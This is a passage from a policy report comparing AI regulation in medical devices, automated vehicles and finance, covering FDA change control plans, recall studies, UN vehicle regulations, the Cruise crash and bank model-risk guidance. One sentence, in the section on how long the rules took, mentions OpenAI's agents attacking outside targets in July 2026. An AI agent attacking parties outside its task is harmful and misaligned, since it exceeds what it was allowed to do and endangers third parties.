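The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The maker sets the pass marks in advance. It keeps the test data separate from the training data, and should generally collect the two at different sites. If an update fails and the maker cannot resolve the cause, the maker records the failure and does not release the update.

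Under the protocol, the maker compares each new version with both the original device and the version before it. If the maker compared it only with the version before it, and each update could lose up to 2 percentage points of sensitivity, five updates in a row could pass while sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%. A comparison with the original would stop this by the second update.

The third part is an impact assessment, which describes the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias against some patients. It also covers the combined effect of all the changes. For instance, a maker might retrain a model on images from a new scanner and separately adjust it for older patients. Each change could be safe alone, but together they might make the device less accurate for older patients scanned with the new scanner.

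### A scan reader under a plan

Suppose the FDA cleared a hypothetical scan reader at 90% sensitivity (the share of tumours it finds) and 85% specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly reports as tumour-free). The plan lets the maker retrain it on new scans from the same type of scanner and kinds of patient. After retraining, specificity must be at least 88%, and tests must rule out a fall in sensitivity of more than 2 percentage points from the cleared version.

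The maker trains two candidates. If doctors used each version on 1,000 people, of whom 100 had a tumour, they could expect these results.

| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | Tumours missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared | 90% | 85% | 10 | 135 |
| Candidate A | 90% | 89% | 10 | 99 |
| Candidate B | 86% | 93% | 14 | 63 |

If candidate A passes its tests, the maker can release it without a new application, but must document the change in its quality records, update the label with the new figures and tell the hospitals. Candidate B fails because it would miss four more tumours. Some hospitals might accept that in return for 72 fewer false alarms, but the maker would have to argue for that trade-off in a new application to the FDA.

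Now suppose the maker uses the same scans to train the reader to spot collapsed lungs as well. Even if the reader does this accurately, the maker must apply again before selling the new function, because the plan does not mention collapsed lungs. The FDA's guidance gives almost the same example, with software that checks the position of feeding tubes.

A change that the plan mentions can also need a new application if the maker departs from the protocol. In this example, the protocol might require a biopsy to confirm which scans show a tumour. If the maker relied on a radiologist's opinion instead, a sensitivity of 90% would mean that the software flagged 90% of the scans the radiologist thought showed a tumour, rather than 90% of those confirmed by biopsy.

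The size of the test set matters as much as the pass mark. With only 100 tumours, the margin of error on a sensitivity of 90% is about 6 points either way, too wide to rule out a 2-point fall. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 860 tumours, though fewer could be enough if the maker ran both versions on the same scans.

### An actual update

The makers of Fibresolve have carried out such an update. The device analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and the FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the first version with the second. The research team included staff of the manufacturer. The first version used only the scan, while the second adds another AI model that also considers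 the patient's age, sex and lung capacity.

The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The new version identified 37 of the 83 (its sensitivity), up from 34, and correctly ruled out the disease in 191 of the other 217 (its specificity), up from 188. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, but the company only had to rule out a fall of 10 percentage points in either measure. It also had to show that sensitivity was above 30% and specificity above 80%, as it had for the first version.

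A 10-point margin is generous for a device that finds only about four cases in ten. The scans were also old, from registries and trials that enrolled patients between 2005 and 2018. The company had already used the same 300 patients to test the first version. Reusing them allows a fair comparison between the two versions, but doctors learn less about how the new one will perform on today's patients. The FDA therefore asks makers to explain how they will add newer data.

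The update also went well beyond routine retraining. The FDA's guidance mentions new inputs, such as a patient's age, as a limited change that a plan might cover, but the company added a second model of a different design to process them. How much a plan restrains a maker therefore depends heavily on how strictly FDA reviewers assess it when it is first submitted.

Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, only 28 had a predetermined change control plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. The share may have risen since the FDA issued final guidance on these plans that December. Makers without a plan still update their products, applying again unless the change is too minor to require it. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of radiology AI devices in which 44.9% had undergone software updates.

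### Recalls of AI devices

The FDA last updated its public list of authorised AI devices on 4 September 2026, according to its *CDRH New* (2026). The list then had 1,614 devices, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that about three quarters of the devices authorised by the end of 2025 were for radiology.

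*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices on this list with the FDA's recall records in November 2024 and found that 60 of them (6.3%) had been recalled. Some had been recalled more than once. Of the 182 recalls in total, 109 involved errors in diagnosis or measurement.

Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. An estimated 96.6% of AI devices got through their first year without a recall. But when an AI device does go wrong, the fault often comes to light early, and better testing before clearance might have caught it.

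Lee and colleagues also checked whether the FDA's public summary of each device reported any clinical validation, either a trial on patients or a test on existing patient data. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and clearance period. The 510(k) pathway does not require a maker to test a device on people before selling it, and the researchers suspect that reviewers therefore miss early failures.

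Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch too soon. Large companies may also be better at noticing faults, so some of their recalls may reflect good monitoring. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

A newer study suggests that the link between missing clinical evidence and recalls is weaker. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024, by which time 43 had been recalled. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for devices with one. After adjusting for other differences between the devices, the study estimated that a typical radiology device with no reported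 safety problems had a 4.9% chance of a recall within a year without a clinical performance study and a 3.7% chance with one. The ranges of uncertainty for these two estimates overlapped almost completely.

Hardware made a bigger difference in their results. The recall rate was 12.1% for products that combined software with equipment and 2.1% for software alone, so some recalls of "AI devices" may have had little to do with AI. The most common problem among the recalled devices was people using them in ways the manufacturer had not expected, which can happen even if the manufacturer retrains its model perfectly.

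AI devices may also compare well with other devices on safety. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.8% of AI devices cleared up to July 2023 had been recalled and 5.2% had reports of harm or malfunction, both lower than the rates for other 510(k) devices. These low rates are only partly reassuring, because hospitals may not notice when software misses a tumour that the radiologist also misses.

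All three studies cover devices that the FDA authorised before it finished its guidance. None compares devices with and without a change control plan, so it is still unknown whether the plans reduce harm. The effect of device law as a whole is also hard to measure. *From model failure to system harm* cites a review in which 16% of 266 reports about AI devices described actual harm, but nobody knows how many times doctors had used the devices without trouble.

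The recall studies expose a weakness that the plans cannot fix. A maker compares each update with the version the FDA cleared, so if nobody tested that version properly on patients, even a successful update meets only an unproven standard. Lee and colleagues propose that the FDA either require prospective trials or issue clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data. Expiring clearances suit software that changes often, since the maker could collect the data while hospitals use the product.

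Even with these gaps, outsiders know far more about how well device law works than about how well the Seoul commitments work. Anyone can look up which devices the FDA authorised, what evidence it published and which devices their makers recalled. The Seoul commitments created no comparable register of failures.

### Principles shared between regulators

Medical regulators have also reached agreement across borders, starting with a small group. In October 2021 the American, British and Canadian regulators published ten principles, *Good machine learning practice for medical device development*. The three regulators named the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), where regulators from several countries develop common approaches, as one place to continue the work.

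The forum adopted its own ten principles in January 2025 in *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (IMDRF, 2025). *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents* (Al-Faruque and Mezher, 2025) describes the new text as "practically identical" to the old one. Chatham House recommends moving from a small group to a larger one for AI in general, but here the larger group took more than three years to endorse almost the same words.

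The principles are as voluntary as a summit declaration, but the officials who agreed on them also review devices. The FDA's guidance cites the 2021 principles as an example of well-defined practice for retraining a model. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report that the Fibresolve protocol follows good machine learning practice. Once a company writes such a practice into a plan and the FDA authorises the plan, the agency can enforce the practice against the company.

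Regulators have also come to similar views on change control. The same three countries published joint principles for the plans in 2023, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*. The EU's Act contains a related exemption, under which a provider that defines future changes during its first assessment does not need a new one when it makes them. It is unclear how much detail the provider must give. The paper treats the American plans as the most developed model to learn from.

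The forum's members also share codes for classifying device problems, from software faults to misleading labels. This work is less visible but may matter more for safety. Ren and colleagues used the codes to combine American reports with safety notices from 18 European countries, so a fault that appeared in Germany could count as evidence about a device on sale in Ohio. IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) extends the forum's AI work to cover a device's whole life.

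This kind of agreement is easier to reach than a treaty on frontier AI. The regulators already do similar jobs, and they have agreed on how to develop and test a device well but not on how many tumours it may miss. Each country still decides which products to let in, so a government gives up little by signing, and patients depend on their national regulator for protection, as before.

### Chatbots outside device law

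Under American law, software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, with some exceptions. The FDA therefore regulates only some of the AI that people use for health, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. A chatbot offered for general conversation may fall outside device law, even if many customers ask it about their symptoms.

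These rules can treat similar uses of AI differently. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company sells software that helps doctors assess photographs of skin lesions. The company must apply again to offer a version directly to patients, because patients using the software alone face risks that the original plan did not address. Yet a patient could send the same photograph to a general chatbot and ask whether the mole looks dangerous. A developer that has never offered its chatbot for medical use may not have submitted anything to the FDA.

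In November 2024, the FDA devoted the first meeting of its digital health advisory committee to generative AI, the technology behind these chatbots (FDA, *Digital Health Center of Excellence Newsletter*, 2024). But by September 2026 it had not authorised any device that uses generative AI or a large language model, according to The Medical Futurist.

In a 2026 discussion paper, with comments due by 19 October, the FDA suggested assessing such devices somewhat as medical schools assess doctors. The maker would first test the device's competence on benchmarks and then confirm its performance in clinical use. This could work better than a fixed list of permitted changes, since nobody can predict every question patients will ask. The paper also raises the problem of device makers building on models they did not train.

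These proposals apply only to products that count as medical devices, so they would leave companies with an incentive to disclaim medical use rather than test for it. A company that tests its chatbot for medical use and advertises the results exposes itself to FDA review, while a competitor that tells users not to rely on its chatbot for medical advice may avoid review, even though patients ask both chatbots the same questions.

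## Automated vehicles: permits, crash reports and UN regulations

Medical regulators share principles, but each still decides which devices to allow on its market. Many vehicle regulators have given up part of that power. If the Dutch authority approves a lane-keeping system under a UN regulation, Japan must accept the approval and cannot require another test. The UN regulations cover only vehicles, but governments on several continents apply them.

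### The forum and its two treaties

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) meets in Geneva three times a year. It belongs to the UN Economic Commission for Europe, but any UN member can take part. Industry associations and other non-governmental groups contribute technical data and sometimes pay for tests, though only governments vote.

WP.29 gives each proposal to one of six working parties of specialists, according to UNECE's *World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29)* (2019). GRVA, the working party for automated vehicles, dates from 2018. Its experts write the technical requirements and test methods, weigh costs against benefits, and send a draft back to WP.29. A committee of the relevant treaty's member countries then votes on the draft.

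Members of the older treaty, the 1958 Agreement, adopt *UN Regulations*. Four-fifths of those present and voting must approve a draft. The UN Secretary-General then notifies every member, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. In a group of 60, blocking a regulation would take 13 objections. The EU casts the votes of its 27 member states, so it can block a regulation on its own.

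A member may also decline to apply a regulation without blocking it. If a government does nothing, the regulation takes effect in its country. Under most other treaties, a new text binds only the countries that ratify it.

A national authority examines a type of vehicle or part and grants a *type approval* if it meets a UN regulation. The manufacturer then certifies that every unit it sells matches that type. The treaty requires other members that apply the same regulation to accept the approval without "any further testing, documentation, certification or marking" (United Nations, 2016).

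Governments can accept this partly because they have a remedy when an approval turns out to be wrong. Suppose France finds that cars approved in Italy don't meet the technical requirements. France tells the Italian authority, which must get the fault corrected and inform the other members. Any of them may ban the cars in the meantime. If the fault remains after three months, or six with an extension, Italy must withdraw its approval.

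According to *The 58 Agreement* (2015), a guide from OICA, the carmakers' international association, a government that applies a UN Regulation is obliged only to accept valid approvals. The government may also admit vehicles that meet some other standard, or have no national requirement at all. A UN Regulation therefore gives a compliant car access to a market but does not by itself keep other cars out. The EU makes many UN Regulations compulsory in its own law, so much of their force comes from regional law.

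### Why the United States stays outside mutual recognition

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and sell them without prior approval, as ETSC's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards* explains. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), checks vehicles after they go on sale and can order recalls. In a policy statement in the Federal Register (2000), NHTSA said the country had never joined the 1958 Agreement because the forum had been mainly European and because NHTSA's enforcement procedures were incompatible with recognising other countries' approvals.

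Members amended the treaty in 1995 to make joining easier, and it accepts self-certification as an alternative to type approval. OICA argues that a self-certifying country could join without difficulty, since a manufacturer could offer a foreign approval as proof of compliance. But NHTSA would then have to accept a foreign official's judgement in place of its own. American consumer groups worried that officials would settle safety rules in Geneva without enough involvement from the American public.

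The United States instead led negotiations with Japan and the European Community on a second treaty, the 1998 Agreement. Under this treaty, countries adopt *global technical regulations* by consensus, so one vote against defeats a draft. The treaty does not provide for mutual recognition. A country that votes in favour must start its own procedure for adopting the regulation, but may decide against adopting it and explain why. Manufacturers in a country do not have to follow a global technical regulation until that country writes it into national law.

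### From lane keeping to driverless cars

WP.29 began with a very limited form of automated driving. Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, took effect on 22 January 2021 and covers systems that drive the car themselves but may ask the human to take over. Mondaq's *UN Regulation on Level 3 Lane Keeping System* lists the conditions for using such a system. The driver must be belted into the driver's seat and available to take over, a data recorder must be working, and the road must have a physical barrier between opposing lanes of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists.

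At first these cars could drive themselves only in one lane and at up to 60 km/h, which made the system mainly a traffic jam assistant, according to the Dutch approval authority RDW (*ALKS*). In June 2022 WP.29 voted to raise the limit to 130 km/h and allow lane changes. The United Nations treaty record now lists 57 parties applying the regulation, including Japan, Nigeria, Pakistan and the EU. The list does not include the United States or China, which both have large driverless taxi services.

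Regulation 171 took effect on 22 September 2024 and covers systems that steer and brake while the driver remains responsible. Drivers may trust such a system too much and stop watching the road. Under the original text, drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel, and the car had to sound an alarm if they looked away from the road for five seconds, according to ERTICO's *New UN regulation paves the way*. If the driver still does not respond, the warnings escalate and the car stops itself safely.

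Experts have since drafted an amendment on hands-off driving and sent it for a vote in June 2026. According to session reports collected by GlobalAutoRegs, Norway had reservations because it thought the change might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. The distinction matters because a driver who is not steering may feel like a passenger while remaining legally responsible for a crash.

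The third step covers cars that do all the driving. On 24 June 2026 WP.29 approved two nearly identical texts on automated driving systems, one under each treaty. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that 12 parties, including the United States, China, Russia and the EU, voted for the global technical regulation, and that Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. The drafting group had held 35 meetings in two years, mostly online.

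In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected the new rules to take effect in about a month. However, the UN Regulation cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, because the United Nations' legal notice (2026) started the six-month objection period on 30 July 2026. The global technical regulation is already on the register, but each country still has to act on it.

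China's industry ministry says that China led the drafting of the core contents of the UN regulation on automated driving systems and is now writing mandatory national standards with more detailed requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The American position is less clear. In its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA asked the public in January whether the draft might conflict with American standards or slow innovation. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that NHTSA also asked that month which of its existing vehicle standards were "vestigial" and could be removed.

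The session reports show how technical this work is. In May 2026 a group called Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. The draft already listed animal behaviour among the situations a car must handle, but some experts asked whether a wider definition would require cars to respond to insects, and they postponed the question until July. Experts also had to search the older rules for requirements that assume a human driver, and submitted 92 amendments to 88 regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

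### What a manufacturer must show

A driverless car has to drive at least as well as a competent human and pose no unreasonable risk. No single test could establish that, so the new regulation combines four tools.

The first is an audit of the manufacturer's *safety management system*, meaning how the company finds hazards, decides whether a design is safe enough and deals with problems after sale. An auditor might ask whether an engineer who discovers a fault can delay a release.

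The manufacturer also writes a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this with requiring every car to meet the same performance figure. For example, a company seeking approval for a taxi that works in a city at night might claim that the taxi gives way to pedestrians as reliably as a competent driver. It might support this with 100,000 simulated crossings, a few hundred on a test track and a record of driving on real streets. It would also have to show that its simulator predicts what happens on the track, because otherwise the simulated crossings would be weak evidence.

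The third tool is testing, which the manufacturer does in simulation, on a track and on public roads. The authority can run its own tests to confirm the results. Finally, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles in use and report on their performance. Each vehicle stores data about safety-related events. Draft guidance sets thresholds for the "critical occurrences" that a company must report, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

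A safety case is like the safety frameworks frontier AI developers write for themselves, but an authority can reject it and keep the vehicle off the market. However, the "unreasonable risk" standard leaves a lot to that authority's judgement. Under mutual recognition, a manufacturer could take a weak safety case to the most lenient authority and sell the car in every country that applies the regulation. Other governments could object only after finding that the car did not comply, which is harder to prove against a broad standard than against a speed limit of 60 km/h.

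Mutual recognition also helps countries with few specialists. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether the draft's requirements on the competence of authorities would apply to those that only receive an approval. The British delegate answered that they would apply only to those that grant one, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A small country can therefore benefit from a German or Japanese assessment without hiring its own simulation experts.

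FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) cautions that the rules are a beginning and do not prove that the technology is safe. Officials seem to agree, since they have extended the drafting group's mandate by three years. In October 2026 the European Commission was already proposing an emergency recovery plan for failures across a whole fleet. A faulty update could cause thousands of cars to make the same mistake on the same day.

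### Permits, crash reports and recalls in the United States

American driverless taxis started carrying passengers years before WP.29 finished its rules. A company needs no federal approval for its driving software if the vehicle meets ordinary safety standards. States decide who may operate on their roads, and their rules differ widely. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial use, while the Public Utilities Commission authorises passenger services. Texas required no state permit for driverless vehicles until it passed a law in 2025.

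The federal government relies mostly on collecting information. NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in June 2021, requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and the more capable kinds of driver assistance. Companies originally had to report a serious crash within one day of learning about it and send an update after ten days. In 2025 NHTSA extended the first deadline to five days and narrowed the list of reportable crashes. In *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), NHTSA asked for approval to collect the reports for another three years, in a form meant to reduce the burden on companies.

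If a company or NHTSA finds a safety defect, the company must recall the vehicles. For driverless cars, a recall often means sending new software, which may not require taking the cars to a garage.

An automated vehicle can repeatedly drive dangerously without causing a reportable crash. In 2025, taxis run by Waymo, the largest American operator, repeatedly drove past school buses in Austin that had stopped for children. The school district's cameras recorded the violations, and Waymo recalled the software in December. The UN system could have an advantage if its "critical occurrences" include such near misses, which depends on where officials set the thresholds.

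### The Cruise case

The most serious test of the American system so far began in San Francisco. In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission let Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), charge for driverless rides across the city at any hour, over the objections of city officials. A week later, after a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated.

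On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi and fled. The taxi braked but struck her and stopped on top of her. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi tried to pull over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the video it saw ended when the taxi first stopped, and it learned of the dragging only from another government agency. The DMV received the full video on 13 October. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate later concluded that staff had tried to play the whole video but probably had internet trouble, and that nobody had mentioned the dragging. Cruise's early written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

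The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide. In November it recalled the software in 950 vehicles, and its chief executive resigned. The following year Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA for incomplete reporting, $500,000 to settle a federal criminal charge over a false report, and $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission. GM stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

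Reporting worked badly at first because regulators depended on Cruise to tell them what its car had done. They learned the truth because there was a video and several agencies were asking questions. They would have needed less help from Cruise with direct access to the car's stored data. The new UN rules on data storage could make such access easier, though officials would still have to ask for the data and know how to read it.

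Permits worked better than fines, though only after someone was hurt. Cruise's three penalties came to about $2.1 million, very little for a company on which GM had spent more than $10 billion. Losing its permits stopped its business in California at once. Under the 1958 Agreement, the authority that approved a faulty vehicle has three months to withdraw the approval, although other governments can ban the vehicle sooner. Quick withdrawal is one of the clearest advantages of a local permit over an international approval.

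### Whether driverless cars crash less

Studies of Waymo's taxis show much lower crash rates than those of human drivers, but the company helped to produce the best-known ones.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a study by Waymo researchers, compares the crash rates of Waymo vehicles with no one at the wheel to those of human-driven vehicles of similar types on similar roads in the same areas. It covers driving in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. Waymo's rate was significantly lower for crashes that caused any injury, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

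In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024), Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues at Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re instead used liability claims from 25.3 million driverless miles. They found nine claims for property damage, 88% fewer than the roughly 78 expected from human drivers in the same areas, and two for injury, 92% fewer than the roughly 26 expected. Police data miss many minor crashes by human drivers. Claims data avoid this problem but include only incidents for which somebody seeks payment.

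| Study | Miles | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Human crash rates on similar roads | 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions |
| Di Lillo and colleagues | 25.3 million | Human insurance claims in the same areas | 92% fewer injury claims |

Neither fleet had driven far enough to establish whether driverless cars prevent deaths. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so one would expect fewer than one death over 56.7 million miles even with human drivers. The results also come only from Waymo's cars, so they are not evidence that another company's software is safe.

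Even if Waymo's cars are as safe as these studies suggest, regulation may not be the reason. Waymo and Cruise held the same kinds of permit in the same city, and shortly before its crash Cruise had also published figures showing fewer collisions than human drivers. Differences between the companies probably mattered more than the permits. Waymo also did well in places with much weaker requirements than California's. California's strict rules may have improved software that Waymo used everywhere, or Waymo may have been cautious enough to build the same cars without them. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare similar fleets under different rules, or the same fleet before and after a state changed its rules.

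Regulation helped people find out how safe automated cars are. Kusano and colleagues took Waymo's crashes from the reports that NHTSA collects, so other researchers can check them. But the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate came from Waymo itself. Requiring every operator to publish its mileage would cost little and make companies much easier to compare.

### How long the rules took

The table dates each UN Regulation from an early draft or formal proposal. Some earlier work is missing, so these are minimum times.

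| Regulation | Draft or proposal | Vote | In force | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 157, lane keeping | January 2019 | June 2020 | January 2021 | 2 years |
| 171, driver assistance | June 2021 | March 2024 | September 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| Automated driving | March 2024 | June 2026 | January 2027 at the earliest | Almost 3 years |

Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly proposed a global technical regulation on automated driving. Canada's delegate traced the work back a decade, to earlier groups on automated steering and intelligent transport.

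That pace was fast enough for driverless cars mainly because the cars took longer to arrive than predicted. The Star's *UN* (2024) reported that in June 2024 UN officials still described the rules as advancing faster than the vehicles. François Guichard, the secretary of GRVA, told Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) that predictions of widespread automated driving had failed to come true for about ten years. By contrast, millions of people were already using driver assistance systems by the time Regulation 171 took effect.

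Faster-moving AI would leave regulators much less time. In September 2026 Amodei thought a dangerous swarm of AI agents could be 6 to 12 months away. If governments had started work on a regulation that July, when OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets, and had worked as quickly as they did on lane keeping, it would have taken effect in July 2028. They would also have needed a treaty and a working party first. WP.29 had both, along with decades of practice and an industry that wanted common rules so it could sell the same car in many countries.

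Part of the delay comes from the six-month objection period, which a new agreement could shorten. Rules about a company's methods may last longer than technical limits. Officials had to amend Regulation 157 to allow automated driving above 60 km/h, whereas a safety case can cover a new kind of driving software without a new regulation. However, officials need skilled staff to judge each safety case.

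NHTSA used investigative powers it already had to order crash reports, so it didn't first need agreement on how safe a driverless car must be. A government with similar powers over AI developers could start collecting incident reports within weeks and use them while it negotiated rules that take longer to agree. Cruise's incomplete reports are a reason to give the government a right to inspect the underlying data from the start.

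## Finance and hiring: what a standing supervisor adds

Bank examiners already have the access to records that California's officials lacked in the Cruise case. They can ask a bank for its files, question the people who built a model, and return months later to see whether anything has changed. Supporters of sector rules count this continuing contact among the main advantages of such rules over a summit declaration, and finance and hiring offer a rough test of that claim. Financial supervisors have mostly set out their expectations about AI in non-binding guidance. New York City has a binding law on hiring software, but the agency that enforces it has no regular contact with most employers about how they hire. If contact matters more than legal force, the financial guidance should have had the larger effect.

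### How American banks check their models

Long before machine learning was widely known, banks used statistical models for tasks such as estimating how likely a borrower is to default and picking out payments that look like money laundering. In April 2011 two American regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued joint guidance on managing the risks of such models. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017.

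The regulators were concerned that a model could be wrong, or that a bank could use a sound model for a job it doesn't suit, such as judging mortgage applicants with a model built for credit cards. The guidance set out three main defences.

1. **Inventory.** The bank lists every model it uses, is developing or has recently retired, with the model's purpose, its known limits and the people responsible for it.
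2. **Independent validation.** People who did not build the model, and do not gain from its use, check its theory, data and test results. They need the skill to find faults and the authority to get them fixed.
3. **Monitoring.** The bank keeps comparing the model's predictions with what happens, and checks that staff still use it as intended.

Suppose a bank's model predicts that 200 of 10,000 borrowers will default within a year, but 320 do. Monitoring detects the gap, and the validators look for the cause. If the economy has worsened, the bank may only need to adjust the model. If the bank has started lending to people younger than those in the model's training data, it may have to stop using the model for them. Staff can use the inventory to find other models that were trained on the same records and may share the fault.

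A medical device maker with a change control plan does much the same, but the FDA must authorise the plan first. A bank could generally start using a new credit model without a regulator's approval, and an examiner might review it months later.

Although SR 11-7 was soft law, banks and their suppliers relied on it heavily, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). In 2025 the OCC told small banks that the guidance did not require them to validate their models every year and should not be read that way, which suggests that some banks may have treated it as a rule. The OCC's later bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), repeats the clarification in a footnote.

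The guidance also spread to firms that bank examiners do not visit. According to the compliance blog RiskTemplate (2026), insurers, asset managers and financial technology companies built their own programmes around it because no other document was as concrete. This complicates the case for supervision, because some of these firms probably just found the advice useful. Some of the pressure may still have reached them indirectly, since insurers have their own regulators and a technology company that sells to banks has to pass its customers' checks.

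### The guidance that replaced SR 11-7

On 17 April 2026 the three regulators withdrew SR 11-7 and issued new guidance. The new guidance still covers validation, monitoring and products bought from suppliers, but the regulators stress that a practice suited to one bank may be wrong for another. According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), they expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

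The OCC also wrote that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". This is a smaller change than it seems, because the same regulators had adopted a general rule in 2021 against criticising banks merely for departing from guidance, and examiners can still object to practices they consider unsafe. But a manager who wants to cut the validation team can now cite the OCC's statement to support the decision.

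The new guidance does not apply to generative AI or AI agents, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing. It still covers a conventional credit-scoring model, but not an agent that collects a borrower's documents and recommends a decision, though the agent could do the borrower the same harm. An article in the trade newspaper American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out these risks themselves. The regulators plan to request information about how banks use AI, which could lead to separate guidance.

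Supporters of sector rules like guidance partly because officials can update it without waiting for a legislature. The American regulators used the same freedom to narrow theirs without a vote in Congress. They removed banks' most novel AI from the main guidance on models just as banks were starting to use the technology.

### New guidance in Singapore, Korea and elsewhere

Singapore's guidelines are wider in scope, covering all financial institutions and all kinds of AI. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued them on 7 October 2026. According to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), MAS expects institutions to assign clear responsibility for AI risks, manage those risks throughout a system's life, control AI from third parties, and match their effort to the risk. A bank also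 remains accountable for AI that another company develops or operates, as CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports. If a supplier's chatbot misleads the bank's customers, MAS can take the matter up with the bank.

MAS began by reviewing how major banks were using AI in 2024, according to Fintech News Singapore. It consulted on a draft from November 2025 to January 2026. In March it released a toolkit developed with 24 industry partners, including a handbook and case studies (MLex's *Singapore rolls out AI risk management toolkit for financial institutions* (2026)). Firms have until October 2027 to meet the expectations on oversight and risk systems, and until October 2028 to meet those on controls during a system's life and on staff and resources, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence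 Risk Management*.

The MAS guidelines will take almost three years to go from first draft to full effect, about as long as the UN regulation on driverless cars. So soft law can also be slow, although the partners who worked on the toolkit could start changing their practices early. MAS will consult again in 2027 on whether firms need more guidance on AI agents (Tan, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*, 2026).

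The August 2026 mapping by Schwab and colleagues lists financial guidance from five other countries. It closed before Singapore's final text appeared. All five documents are soft law, and each relies on a supervisor's existing relationship with its firms.

| Country | Document | Existing supervision behind it |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI guidelines for the financial sector | Ordinary supervision of financial soundness |
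| United Kingdom | Joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience | Rules on keeping services running |
| United Arab Emirates | Guidance note on consumer protection | Protection of financial customers |
| Israel | List of warning signs | Controls on money laundering and terrorist financing |
| India | Report of an advisory committee | Ordinary supervision of financial soundness |

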